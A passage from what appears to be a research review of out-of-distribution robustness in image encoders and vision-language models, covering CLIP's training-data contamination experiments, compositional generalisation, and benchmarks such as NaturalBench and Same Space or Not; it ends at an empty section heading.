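The best encoders also score close together on ImageNet-Sketch, but much lower. SigLIP 2 leads PE-core-G by 0.9 points, and neither exceeds CoCa's 77.6%. Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the list of 1,000 classes, which keeps scores on ordinary photographs to around 85%. Some drawings may also lack the details that separate similar classes, such as the colours that distinguish two breeds of dog.

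ImageNet-A still separates small models from large ones very clearly, with a range from 55.0% to 93.2%. At the top it is much less useful. MoE-ViE-H's lead of 0.6 points over PE-core-G amounts to 45 of the 7,500 photographs. For a score $p$ on $n$ photographs, the 95% margin of sampling error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.932 \times 0.068}{7{,}500}} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 points, as large as the lead itself. MoE-ViE-H's error rate of 6.8% is also within the range of 5% to 16% that Guo estimated for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, so further gains would be hard to interpret.

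ObjectNet leaves more room for improvement, but PE-core-G and SigLIP 2 are only 0.2 points apart on its usual 113 classes. When Bolya and colleagues tested them on all 313 classes, PE-core-G's score fell from 88.2% to 79.0% and SigLIP 2's from 88.0% to 78.1%. InternVL-C, an encoder with 5.5 billion parameters, fell further, from 80.6% to 67.2%. The full version is therefore harder and better for identifying models that do well mainly on ImageNet's classes, but the two leaders are still less than a point apart on it.

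The same two encoders are much further apart on a test with 2,101 classes from iNaturalist, where PE-core-G scores 41.1% and SigLIP 2 scores 31.5%. But that test depends heavily on knowing the names of rare species, so it doesn't measure how well a model recognises familiar objects in unusual poses, places or media.

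## Do pretrained models generalise, or have they seen such images before?

CLIP might score well on ImageNet-R because it can recognise objects in media it has never seen, or because its training images from the web already include many paintings and sketches. The score alone can't settle which is true. Researchers have therefore trained new models on data from which they removed particular kinds of image. They have considered four main explanations:

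- The training data contain near-copies of the test images, such as slightly cropped versions.
- The data contain other images in the same style, which is called domain contamination.
- The data are so varied that the model learns features that also work on unfamiliar kinds of image.
- Captions teach a model more than class labels do.

### Data or captions?

CLIP was trained on more images than earlier classifiers, from different sources, with captions instead of labels and a contrastive objective, and it used text prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

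They measured a model's effective robustness, which is how far it exceeds the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ takes a model's ImageNet accuracy and gives the usual accuracy of ImageNet-trained models with that score on the harder test set. For example, the original CLIP matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet but scored 35 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. If the ResNet-101 is typical, that difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

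To test whether training on captions makes a network more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and these texts with CLIP's objective, and another on the same photographs with their class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness. When they started training from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

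They also tried the reverse, using varied images with almost no text. They trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the harder test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

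Changing the prompts or using other contrastive methods on ImageNet made little difference either. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so size alone couldn't explain CLIP's advantage. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images was the main cause.

Captions may still help somewhat. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that CLIP models consistently did better on new styles than classifiers trained with labels. They attribute this to the richer information in captions. Both kinds of model improved when the training images covered more styles.

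Even if the training images are the cause, three of the four explanations remain possible. YFCC-15M may contain many renditions, because its images come from Flickr, where Hendrycks and colleagues found many of ImageNet-R's images.

### Removing the images closest to the test sets

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined the role of near-copies. They used a trained CLIP model to turn every image into a vector. For each test image $t_i$, they then found the most similar image in a training set $D$:

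$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D}\ \cos\big(u(t_i),\,u(x)\big)$$

Here $u$ is CLIP's image network. The similarity reflects both content and style, so a sketch of a dog will usually be more similar to another sketch of a dog than to a photograph of a dog.

The web collection LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 1.0% of those in ImageNet-R. It contained near-duplicates of only five photographs in ImageNet-A and none in ObjectNet. Near-duplicates could therefore account for at most about three points of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

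Less exact matches might matter more. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity near 1. But this doesn't prove the similar images caused the correct answers, because clear drawings of common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have lookalikes online.

To test for a causal effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They call the full set of values $s_i(D)$ the similarity gap between a training set and a test set. Their aim was to give LAION the same similarity gap as ImageNet:

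1. They removed duplicates and very similar images within LAION, which left about 200 million images.
2. They added ImageNet's training photographs, each with a caption such as "a photo of a dog".
3. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet training photograph.
4. They removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that photograph.
5. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining images.

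For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.6, this procedure removes a LAION sketch whose similarity to the test sketch is 0.7 but keeps one at 0.55. The procedure is run separately for each test set.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
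| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |

CLIP still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch when trained without 8.3 million of its original images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. That estimate may be somewhat low, since Taesiri and colleagues measured 19.4% for a ResNet-18 with similar ImageNet accuracy. CLIP leads by at least 25 points on either figure.

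Using the 14% estimate, CLIP's lead was about 36 points before the removal and 31 afterwards, so the closest images accounted for only about 15% of it. The changes on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are small enough to be due to chance. It is therefore fairly clear that most of CLIP's accuracy doesn't depend on training images that are unusually close to the test images.

However, the procedure left many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed the most similar sketches of dogs but kept most sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP had combined what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about sketches from other drawings.

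### Removing the renditions

A year later, much of the same group addressed this problem by trying to remove every rendition, whether or not it resembled a test image (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They first labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images were photographs or realistic computer images with fine texture, and renditions were pictures with flat or simplified textures. Images that mixed the two, such as collages, were ambiguous.

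They used these labels to train classifiers that sort images by style. To keep the datasets clean, they set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the validation images accepted as natural or as renditions were correctly classified. These thresholds left 63.7% of LAION's 200 million images unassigned. The two resulting datasets are LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

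They then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and on three other sets of the same size. In two of these, they replaced 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions. The third was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy on test sets they had cleaned with the same classifiers.

| Training set, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
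| With 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| With 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP's accuracy on them fell to less than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The first two rows are especially informative to compare because their training sets are the same size and differ mainly in style. The sets may also differ in which objects they show, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the classes.

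On renditions, CLIP lost most of its advantage in effective robustness over ImageNet-trained models. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. That is plausible, but PE-core-G, a leading recent encoder, was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, almost 100 times as many as the largest set in this experiment.

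In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a less compute-intensive approach, making a trained CLIP model forget the styles in DomainNet. They trained its image network until a small classifier could no longer distinguish its features for DomainNet images from those for random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary training.

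This is weaker evidence about style because accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, by 7.4 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 0.8. The model seems to have become worse at recognising DomainNet's images in particular, rather than sketches in general.

### Photographs in ImageNet-R

Contamination also affects the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 random ImageNet-R images by hand and found 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones. Their classifiers gave higher estimates of the share of natural images in the whole dataset, 3.6% at the strict thresholds and 9.8% at the ordinary ones. The hand count is probably more reliable for clear photographs, but the boundary is hard to draw because some renditions in ImageNet-R, such as toys and embroidery, are themselves photographs of textured objects.

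Other test sets have the same problem. In the hand-labelled samples, 10.1% of DomainNet's paintings were natural images, and 11.1% of its photographs were renditions.

Photographs misplaced in rendition test sets can raise the score of a model trained on photographs. The LAION-Natural model averaged 22.0% on the original rendition test sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones, while the model trained on a random sample dropped by only about one point. Cleaning may have made the tests harder in other ways, because it also removed many renditions that the classifiers used for cleaning were unsure about. Only 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images remained.

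### How many renditions does a model need?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportion of renditions while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They plotted each model's average accuracy on photographs against its average accuracy on renditions, and took the best mixture to be the one furthest from the origin. With accuracies $a_N$ and $a_R$, that distance is

$$\sqrt{a_N^2 + a_R^2}$$

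The paper's main text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the plot's caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. A 1:1 ratio falls within both ranges.

At the largest scale, an equal mix of renditions and photographs wasn't possible, because LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images. Using nearly all of them in a set of 57 million gives a ratio of about 1:2.6. The model trained on this set scores 57.1 on the cleaned test sets by the formula above, compared with 56.4 for the one with 13 million renditions and 43.5 for LAION-Natural. Somebody who cares mostly about photographs would want fewer renditions than the mix that scores best on this measure.

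Another experiment kept the number of natural images fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore teach a model something useful about renditions, but each added rendition helps much more than an added photograph.

### Why the 2023 and 2024 results are compatible

The 2023 paper concludes that images close to the test sets can't explain CLIP's accuracy, while the 2024 paper concludes that renditions in the training data explain much of it. The two experiments removed different images, so these conclusions need not conflict.

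The strictest version of the 2023 experiment removed 12.4 million images that were too close to any of six test sets. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues later ran their style classifiers on the remaining 187 million, they found that at least 6.4%, or about 12 million, were renditions. The original 200 million had included about 16 million clear renditions, so the experiment had removed only about a quarter of them.

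The remaining images could also be similar to the test images. The 2023 procedure matched LAION to ImageNet only by the closest image to each test image, without limiting how many others were nearly as close. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training images whose similarity was more than 90% of the cut-off. For ImageNet-Sketch, there were 8.9 million such images in the reduced LAION set and 131,087 in ImageNet.

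A model can thus do well on a sketch of a dog without having seen a nearly identical sketch, but it does much worse if it has seen hardly any sketches. The 2023 paper's suggestion that CLIP learns more general features from large and varied data is still partly right, although the data has to include renditions for the model to do well on them.

### Combining known classes with known styles

Neither experiment shows whether the model needs sketches of dogs in particular or sketches of other things are enough. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar parts, such as a known class in a known style.

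Kempf and colleagues tested this by training small CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures of images. Every training set contained photographs of all the classes, and some also contained DomainNet's clip art, paintings, infographics and quick drawings of all the classes. The researchers varied which classes were included as sketches, and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes. Only the model in the last row was trained on any sketches of those classes.

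| Training images in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

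Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes didn't help, and it slightly lowered accuracy when the model had already seen the four other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that has seen sketches of cats but never of dogs, for example, may learn that a sketch is probably a cat. This shortcut would cause errors in the test, where the models chose among all the DomainNet classes.

To check this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy then rose by 7.9 points without the other styles and by 8.8 points with them. In the best case, the model reached 36.9% without seeing any sketches of the tested classes, about 70% of the way from the photographs-only result to the result with sketches of those classes.

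Models don't always generalise across styles. When trained on quick drawings of only some classes, the models scored 50.7% on quick drawings of those classes and 1.7% on quick drawings of the others. Their features for quick drawings also overlapped less with their features for other styles. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model must process two styles similarly before it can apply what it learned about a class in one style to the other.

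They also think such combining could explain why CLIP did so well in the 2023 removal experiment, though they note other factors may have contributed.

#### Why the variety of combinations matters

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studied the same ability with simpler images, which varied in properties such as shape and colour. With ten shapes and ten colours there are 100 combinations, and the researchers controlled how many the model saw. Seeing more distinct shapes, colours and combinations helped the model recognise new combinations, but seeing more images of the same combinations didn't.

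They found that greater variety led the network to represent an image as a sum of separate parts. If the vector for a drawing of a dog is the sum of a "dog" vector and a "drawing" vector, then

$$u_{\text{dog, drawing}} = u_{\text{dog, photo}} + u_{\text{cat, drawing}} - u_{\text{cat, photo}}$$

The "cat" and "photo" parts cancel out, so a model could work out where drawings of dogs belong without having seen any. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with representations of this kind needs to see each shape and each colour in only two combinations to recognise all the rest. CLIP and the self-supervised DINO models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

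Results for combinations of objects are more encouraging. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, had CLIP models match photographs with captions. They compared photographs whose objects had appeared together in the training data with photographs whose objects had only appeared apart. CLIP did almost as well on the new combinations. Its success depended on how often each object had appeared, which they averaged with the geometric mean:

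$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}$$

If one object appeared a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is only 10,000, so the rarer object limits the result. The model may have seen some of these combinations in training, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object in an image only if the caption also mentioned it. They didn't test styles, which are harder to detect automatically.

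*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) also reports that image generators produce new combinations more reliably after training on many different combinations than after seeing the same ones more often. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) notes that even large models are still less accurate on unseen combinations.

The best-supported explanation for CLIP's performance on renditions is thus domain contamination (its training data already contains many renditions) and a limited ability to combine classes and styles. Near-copies of test images contribute little. CLIP can recognise drawings of a class it has never seen drawn, but only after training on many other drawings, and drawings of the class itself still help.

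### Did CLIP also see hard photographs in training?

By contrast, near-copies of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet images are extremely rare in LAION, and removing the closest LAION images barely changed the scores. Models don't need renditions in their training data to reach this robustness on photographs either. All the models trained on parts of LAION had similar effective robustness on photographs, including the one trained on LAION-Natural, which was filtered to exclude renditions.

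CLIP's advantage on these test sets must therefore come mainly from its training photographs. Objects appear in many more settings on the web than in ImageNet. The reduced LAION set from the ObjectNet removal experiment still had about 1.6 million images close to the cut-off, compared with 52,277 in ImageNet. A model could learn a lot from so many moderately similar photographs even if none of them closely matches a test image.

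These experiments don't show that CLIP can recognise objects in poses or settings it has never seen. LAION may contain many photographs of overturned chairs, and none of the experiments removed such pictures as a group. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as the "domain" of ImageNet-A, whose photographs are hard for many reasons. A test of pose alone would be more practical. Researchers could remove every training photograph that shows a chair at an unusual angle, keep photographs of other objects at such angles, train a new model on the rest, and measure how well it recognises overturned chairs.

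## Which natural images still defeat vision-language models?

An image-text encoder chooses from a list of class names, whereas a vision-language model such as GPT, Gemini, Claude or Qwen-VL answers in free text. In the usual design, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network converts these into the kind of vectors that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the converted vectors and the question. Users can therefore ask how many objects there are or which way they face, as well as what they are. But a wrong answer may result from the image encoder, the language model or the way researchers score the text, so it no longer shows that the model failed to recognise something.

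### From a text answer to a class

A model may answer "Brooklyn Bridge" when the ImageNet class is "suspension bridge". Researchers need a rule for converting such answers into classes, and earlier studies with different rules disagreed about whether vision-language models classify images as well as CLIP does. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three protocols on ImageNet photographs:

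- **Open-world:** the model names the object freely, after a few examples that show how specific to be.
- **Multiple-choice:** the model picks one of four class names, one of which is correct.
- **Closed-world:** the prompt lists all 1,000 class names, and the model has to pick one.

In the open-world protocol, a text encoder $t$ turns the answer $a$ and every class name $c$ into vectors, and the nearest class name becomes the prediction:

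$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\ \cos\big(t(a),\,t(c)\big)$$

In the closed-world protocol, models sometimes gave a name that wasn't on the list. This happened for 0.9% of images with InternVL3.5 and 26.8% with LLaVA-OneVision. Earlier studies had counted all such answers as errors. Kisel and colleagues also scored them with the nearest-name rule.

| Model | Open-world | Closed-world, strict | Closed-world, nearest name |
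|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

On the same photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored 18.6 points higher when it could answer freely than under the strict closed-world rule, so poor recognition can't explain the difference.

Multiple-choice questions, by contrast, can overstate a model's accuracy when the wrong options are easy to rule out. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random classes. For a photo of a beagle, these might be a teapot, a volcano and a violin. Its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the labelled one, and to 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 class names.

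### Relabelling 625 ImageNet classes

Wrong labels also lower the scores. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes. These classes exclude most wild animals, which take expert knowledge to label. The annotators marked every ImageNet class they could see in each image, with the top 20 model predictions on screen as a reminder.

They found one class in 57.8% of the images, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. In 9.6% of the images, they found at least one class, but not the one on the original label. Including the images with no class, 13.8% have an original label that is unsupported.

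Under the new labels, an answer is right if it matches any class in the picture. If the picture contains no class, every model's answer counts as right. The table compares GPT-4o with SigLIP 2, which is an image-text encoder, and EVA-02, which is a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The last two columns cover images that contain exactly one class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
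|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 84.1% | 87.1% | 92.6% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% | 26.8% |

Under the new labels, GPT-4o trails EVA-02 by 7.7 points instead of 13.7. Under the original labels, 23.6% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, and about 40% of these count as right under the new ones. Up to half of those corrections may come from images without any ImageNet class, where no answer could have been correct. Of all its answers, 3.6% matched the original labels but count as wrong under the new ones.

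EVA-02 gained 5.7 points and lost 5.8, so its score barely changed. It did worst of the three on images whose original label was wrong, probably because it had learned the labelling habits of ImageNet's workers along with the objects.

A large share of the errors once blamed on vision-language models came from the labels. Even so, GPT-4o trails EVA-02 by ten points on images with one class and a correct original label. Some of these errors are still naming errors. Qwen3-VL, for example, called a lens cap a "camera lens", which isn't an ImageNet class.

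The new labels aren't perfect either. Annotators rechecked images where the original label was wrong and GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. This time they saw GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous suggestions, and in about half of the cases they accepted it, alone or alongside their own label. Seeing a plausible suggestion may have made them more willing to agree with it.

The same caution applies to ImageNet-Hard, which also has many wrong labels. Even with corrected labels, the best model in Guo's 2026 check missed about a third of the images that contain a known class. Its accuracy of about two thirds is clearly better than the 39.0% of the best model in 2023, although the earlier score covered the whole set.

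### Questions that need no image

Tests with written questions have another weakness, because a model may guess the answer without using the picture. The *NaturalBench* project page gives the example "What is the capital of Massachusetts?", from a test that is supposed to measure visual understanding. If the text alone gives away the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and a model guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its accuracy without images is

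$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With four options and 40% of the answers given away, that is 55%.

In *NaturalBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by splitting each of six popular tests in half. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from one half, without the images, and tested it on the other half. It scored far above chance, and on some tests it matched LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model they had fine-tuned with the images. GPT-3.5 benefited from unbalanced answers. In one test, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" was "yes" 97.5% of the time.

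Newer tests can have this weakness too. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests models on visual illusions and anomalies rather than ordinary photographs. It reports that GPT-4-Turbo, without any images, scored 39.6% overall, compared with 29.1% for random choice, and 88.0% in one of the six categories. With the images, a version of GPT-5 averaged only 35.2% on the whole test, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 69.2%.

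### How NaturalBench pairs its photographs

Li, Lin and colleagues designed their own test so that guessing from the question can't work. NaturalBench uses unedited pictures from Flickr30K and DOCCI, two collections of images with captions. For the Flickr30K part, they proceeded as follows:

1. They searched for pairs of pictures that two encoders, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched with the wrong captions. This gave about 2,000 pairs, most of them similar in appearance and content.
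2. Annotators discarded about 800 pairs in which one caption described both pictures.
3. ChatGPT received the two captions, without the pictures, and wrote questions with opposite answers. One question should have the answer "yes" for the first picture and "no" for the second, and another the reverse.
4. Two annotators answered each question from the picture, with "unanswerable" as a third option. A question stayed only if both gave the expected answer. If they didn't, ChatGPT could try again up to three times.

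The checking matters because captions omit details. For example, one rejected question asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, but the answer was "yes" for both pictures.

For the pictures $i_0$ and $i_1$ with captions $t_0$ and $t_1$, an encoder with similarity score $S$ makes a mismatch if

$$S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_0,t_1)\quad\text{or}\quad S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_1,t_0)\quad\text{or}\quad S(i_1,t_1) < S(i_0,t_1)\quad\text{or}\quad S(i_1,t_1) < S(i_1,t_0)$$

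This is a form of adversarial filtering, but the filter models are encoders, not the vision-language models under test. Li, Lin and colleagues stress that they did not target any of the tested models. However, many of those models use a version of CLIP as their image encoder, so they may share some of the errors that the filter selected.

The English part contains 7,600 image-question pairs, of which 5,800 are yes-or-no and 1,800 have two written options. Another 2,400 pairs are in Chinese or Hindi.

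### The group score

Each group has two pictures and two questions, which makes four combinations. The group score gives a point only if the model gets all four right. If it guesses at random, the chance of a point is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 6.25\%$$

A model that always answers "yes" gets exactly two of the four answers right in every yes-or-no group, and so does a model that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second regardless of the picture. Both have an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a group score of zero.

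The table also gives the group score we would expect if a model's errors were independent, which is its ordinary accuracy raised to the fourth power. For GPT-4o this is $0.816^4$, or 44.3%.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Same question right for both pictures | Group score | Group score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
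| Llama 3.2 Vision, larger version | 77.0% | 55.1% | 29.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

The human figures come from three people who had not helped to build the test. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, scored more than 50 points below them. Li, Lin and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in 2025, and o3 narrowed the gap to 37 points. In ordinary accuracy the gap is 11 points. It is larger in the group score because one wrong answer fails the whole group.

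Both newcomers are now well behind the leading models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. MMVP, an older test with 300 questions about 150 pairs of similar natural images, is a rough substitute. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 87.7% of the questions correctly and got both questions right for 77.3% of the pairs.

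In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) ran 11 smaller open models on NaturalBench and three other established tests. They checked whether a model that picks an option also accepts it, and rejects the others, when asked about each one separately. Consistency was well below accuracy. For example, on photographs from COCO, InternVL3-8B picked the right option 93.2% of the time, but its separate yes-or-no judgements, taken together, were only 54.1% accurate. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 77.5% and 45.5%.

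### Answer bias

Some groups of questions are easier than others, which should push group scores above what independent errors would give, as it does for people. The 2024 models score below that level because they tend to repeat an answer. A model that says "yes" for both pictures gets one right and one wrong. Li, Lin and colleagues found that models favoured "yes" in yes-or-no questions and "B" in multiple-choice ones.

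They measured the effect by changing the threshold at which a model switches between two answers. For a question $q$, a picture $i$ and candidate answers $a_0$ and $a_1$, the model gives $a_0$ if

$$P(a_0\mid q,i) - P(a_1\mid q,i) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is normally 0. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 0.9 for a picture where "yes" is correct, and by 0.3 for one where "no" is correct. The model then answers "yes" to both, although the difference is larger for the first picture. With $\tau = 0.6$, it gets both right.

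When Li, Lin and colleagues tuned $\tau$ for each group so that the model gave each answer twice, GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of this gain comes from a higher chance level, which rises from 6.25% to 16.7% because there are only six ways to give each answer twice. The adjustment also uses information that a model given one picture and one question wouldn't have, as they acknowledge. Still, the gain shows that many wrong answers came from a poor threshold rather than an inability to tell the pictures apart.

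o3's group score is no longer below the value for independent errors, so its answer bias is probably much weaker. Small models can still have an extreme answer bias. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B scored 49.0% on two-way questions, and its recall averaged exactly 50% over the two answers, as it would if the model gave the same answer every time. The best models in the same comparison, including Gemini 3 Flash, reached 67.0%.

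### Recognition and counting

Failure to recognise a clearly visible object in a photograph now accounts for few of the strongest models' errors, and many of the rest concern names or labels. Artworks can still be difficult when naming their subjects requires specialist knowledge. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models on unedited images of Christian art. They scored between 82% and 90% on one collection, but most scored only 45% to 60% on another. Many people couldn't name the figures either, so these errors don't make the images natural hard examples.

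*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that seemed easy to people but that the leading chatbots had failed in October 2025. Students on a university AI course proposed the questions, and the researchers removed those that models solved easily. Of the 235 questions, 43 combine an image with text and require a written answer. The researchers sorted these by skill rather than by whether the image is a photograph, so the scores don't describe natural images alone.

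| Model | Accuracy on the image questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% |

The scores at the bottom are low partly because the students chose questions that models of that generation had failed. Newer models have solved many of them. With 43 questions, the standard error is about six points, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

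On the 21 counting questions, no model scored above 57.1%, and many scored 30% to 40%. The best model scored even lower, 41.7%, on recognising attributes and patterns, but that category has only six questions. Santelmo and colleagues had no human baseline. Counting may be easier in ordinary photographs than in their selection. *Reason Through the Latent!* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the counting questions in BLINK, an older collection of visual tasks.

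### Spatial relations and viewpoint

GPT-5 did better on BLINK's spatial-relation questions, which ask where one object in a photograph is in relation to another, scoring 89.5%. On NaturalBench's photographs, models had more trouble with orientation, or which way something faces, than with what is near, far, to the right or on top. Even GPT-4o struggled with questions such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?"

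The largest failures occur when a model has to combine several views of a scene. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, tested this with 1,000 sets of four pictures. Three show the same room from different positions, and the fourth shows it after a deliberate change, such as removing a lamp or turning a chair. The model has to pick out the picture of the changed room. All the pictures are computer renderings of virtual rooms, not natural images.

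| Change to the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Fable 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1% | 46.5% | 39.6% | 97.0% |
| Object replaced or given a new look | 83.2% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 97.0% |
| Room mirrored | 64.4% | 19.8% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| Object removed | 61.4% | 30.7% | 31.7% | 98.0% |
| Object moved | 27.2% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 71.6% |
| Object rotated | 7.2% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 76.0% |
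| All changes | 39.7% | 20.6% | 19.3% | 83.3% |

Random guessing would give 25%. Models can score lower because many sets include an unchanged view that looks different, such as one where the camera angle hides an object. In an early version of the test, most wrong answers were this view. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with a clear frontal view, Astra Pro found every removed or swapped object, and its accuracy on moved objects rose from under 30% to over 60%. It could therefore detect visible changes, but often couldn't tell a change in the room from a change in camera position.

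Accuracy also overstates how much the models worked out. Cao and colleagues had people check each explanation, and 29.5% of the six models' correct choices lacked valid support. Astra Pro scored 34.9% when only correct choices with valid support were counted.

Models might not do equally badly on photographs of real rooms, but photographs aren't necessarily easier. *Frame Evidence* (2026), another test with several images per question, reports separate scores for captured and rendered images. All six open models it lists did slightly worse on the captured images (23.0% to 32.5%) than on the rendered ones (25.9% to 35.2%). This is only weak evidence about the effect of realism, because the two groups have different questions and the models are much smaller than Astra Pro.

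These failures differ from the pose errors of older classifiers, which might misidentify an overturned bus. In *Same Space or Not*, a model may name every object correctly and still not notice that a chair has turned by 60 degrees.

### Is the image encoder or the language model at fault?

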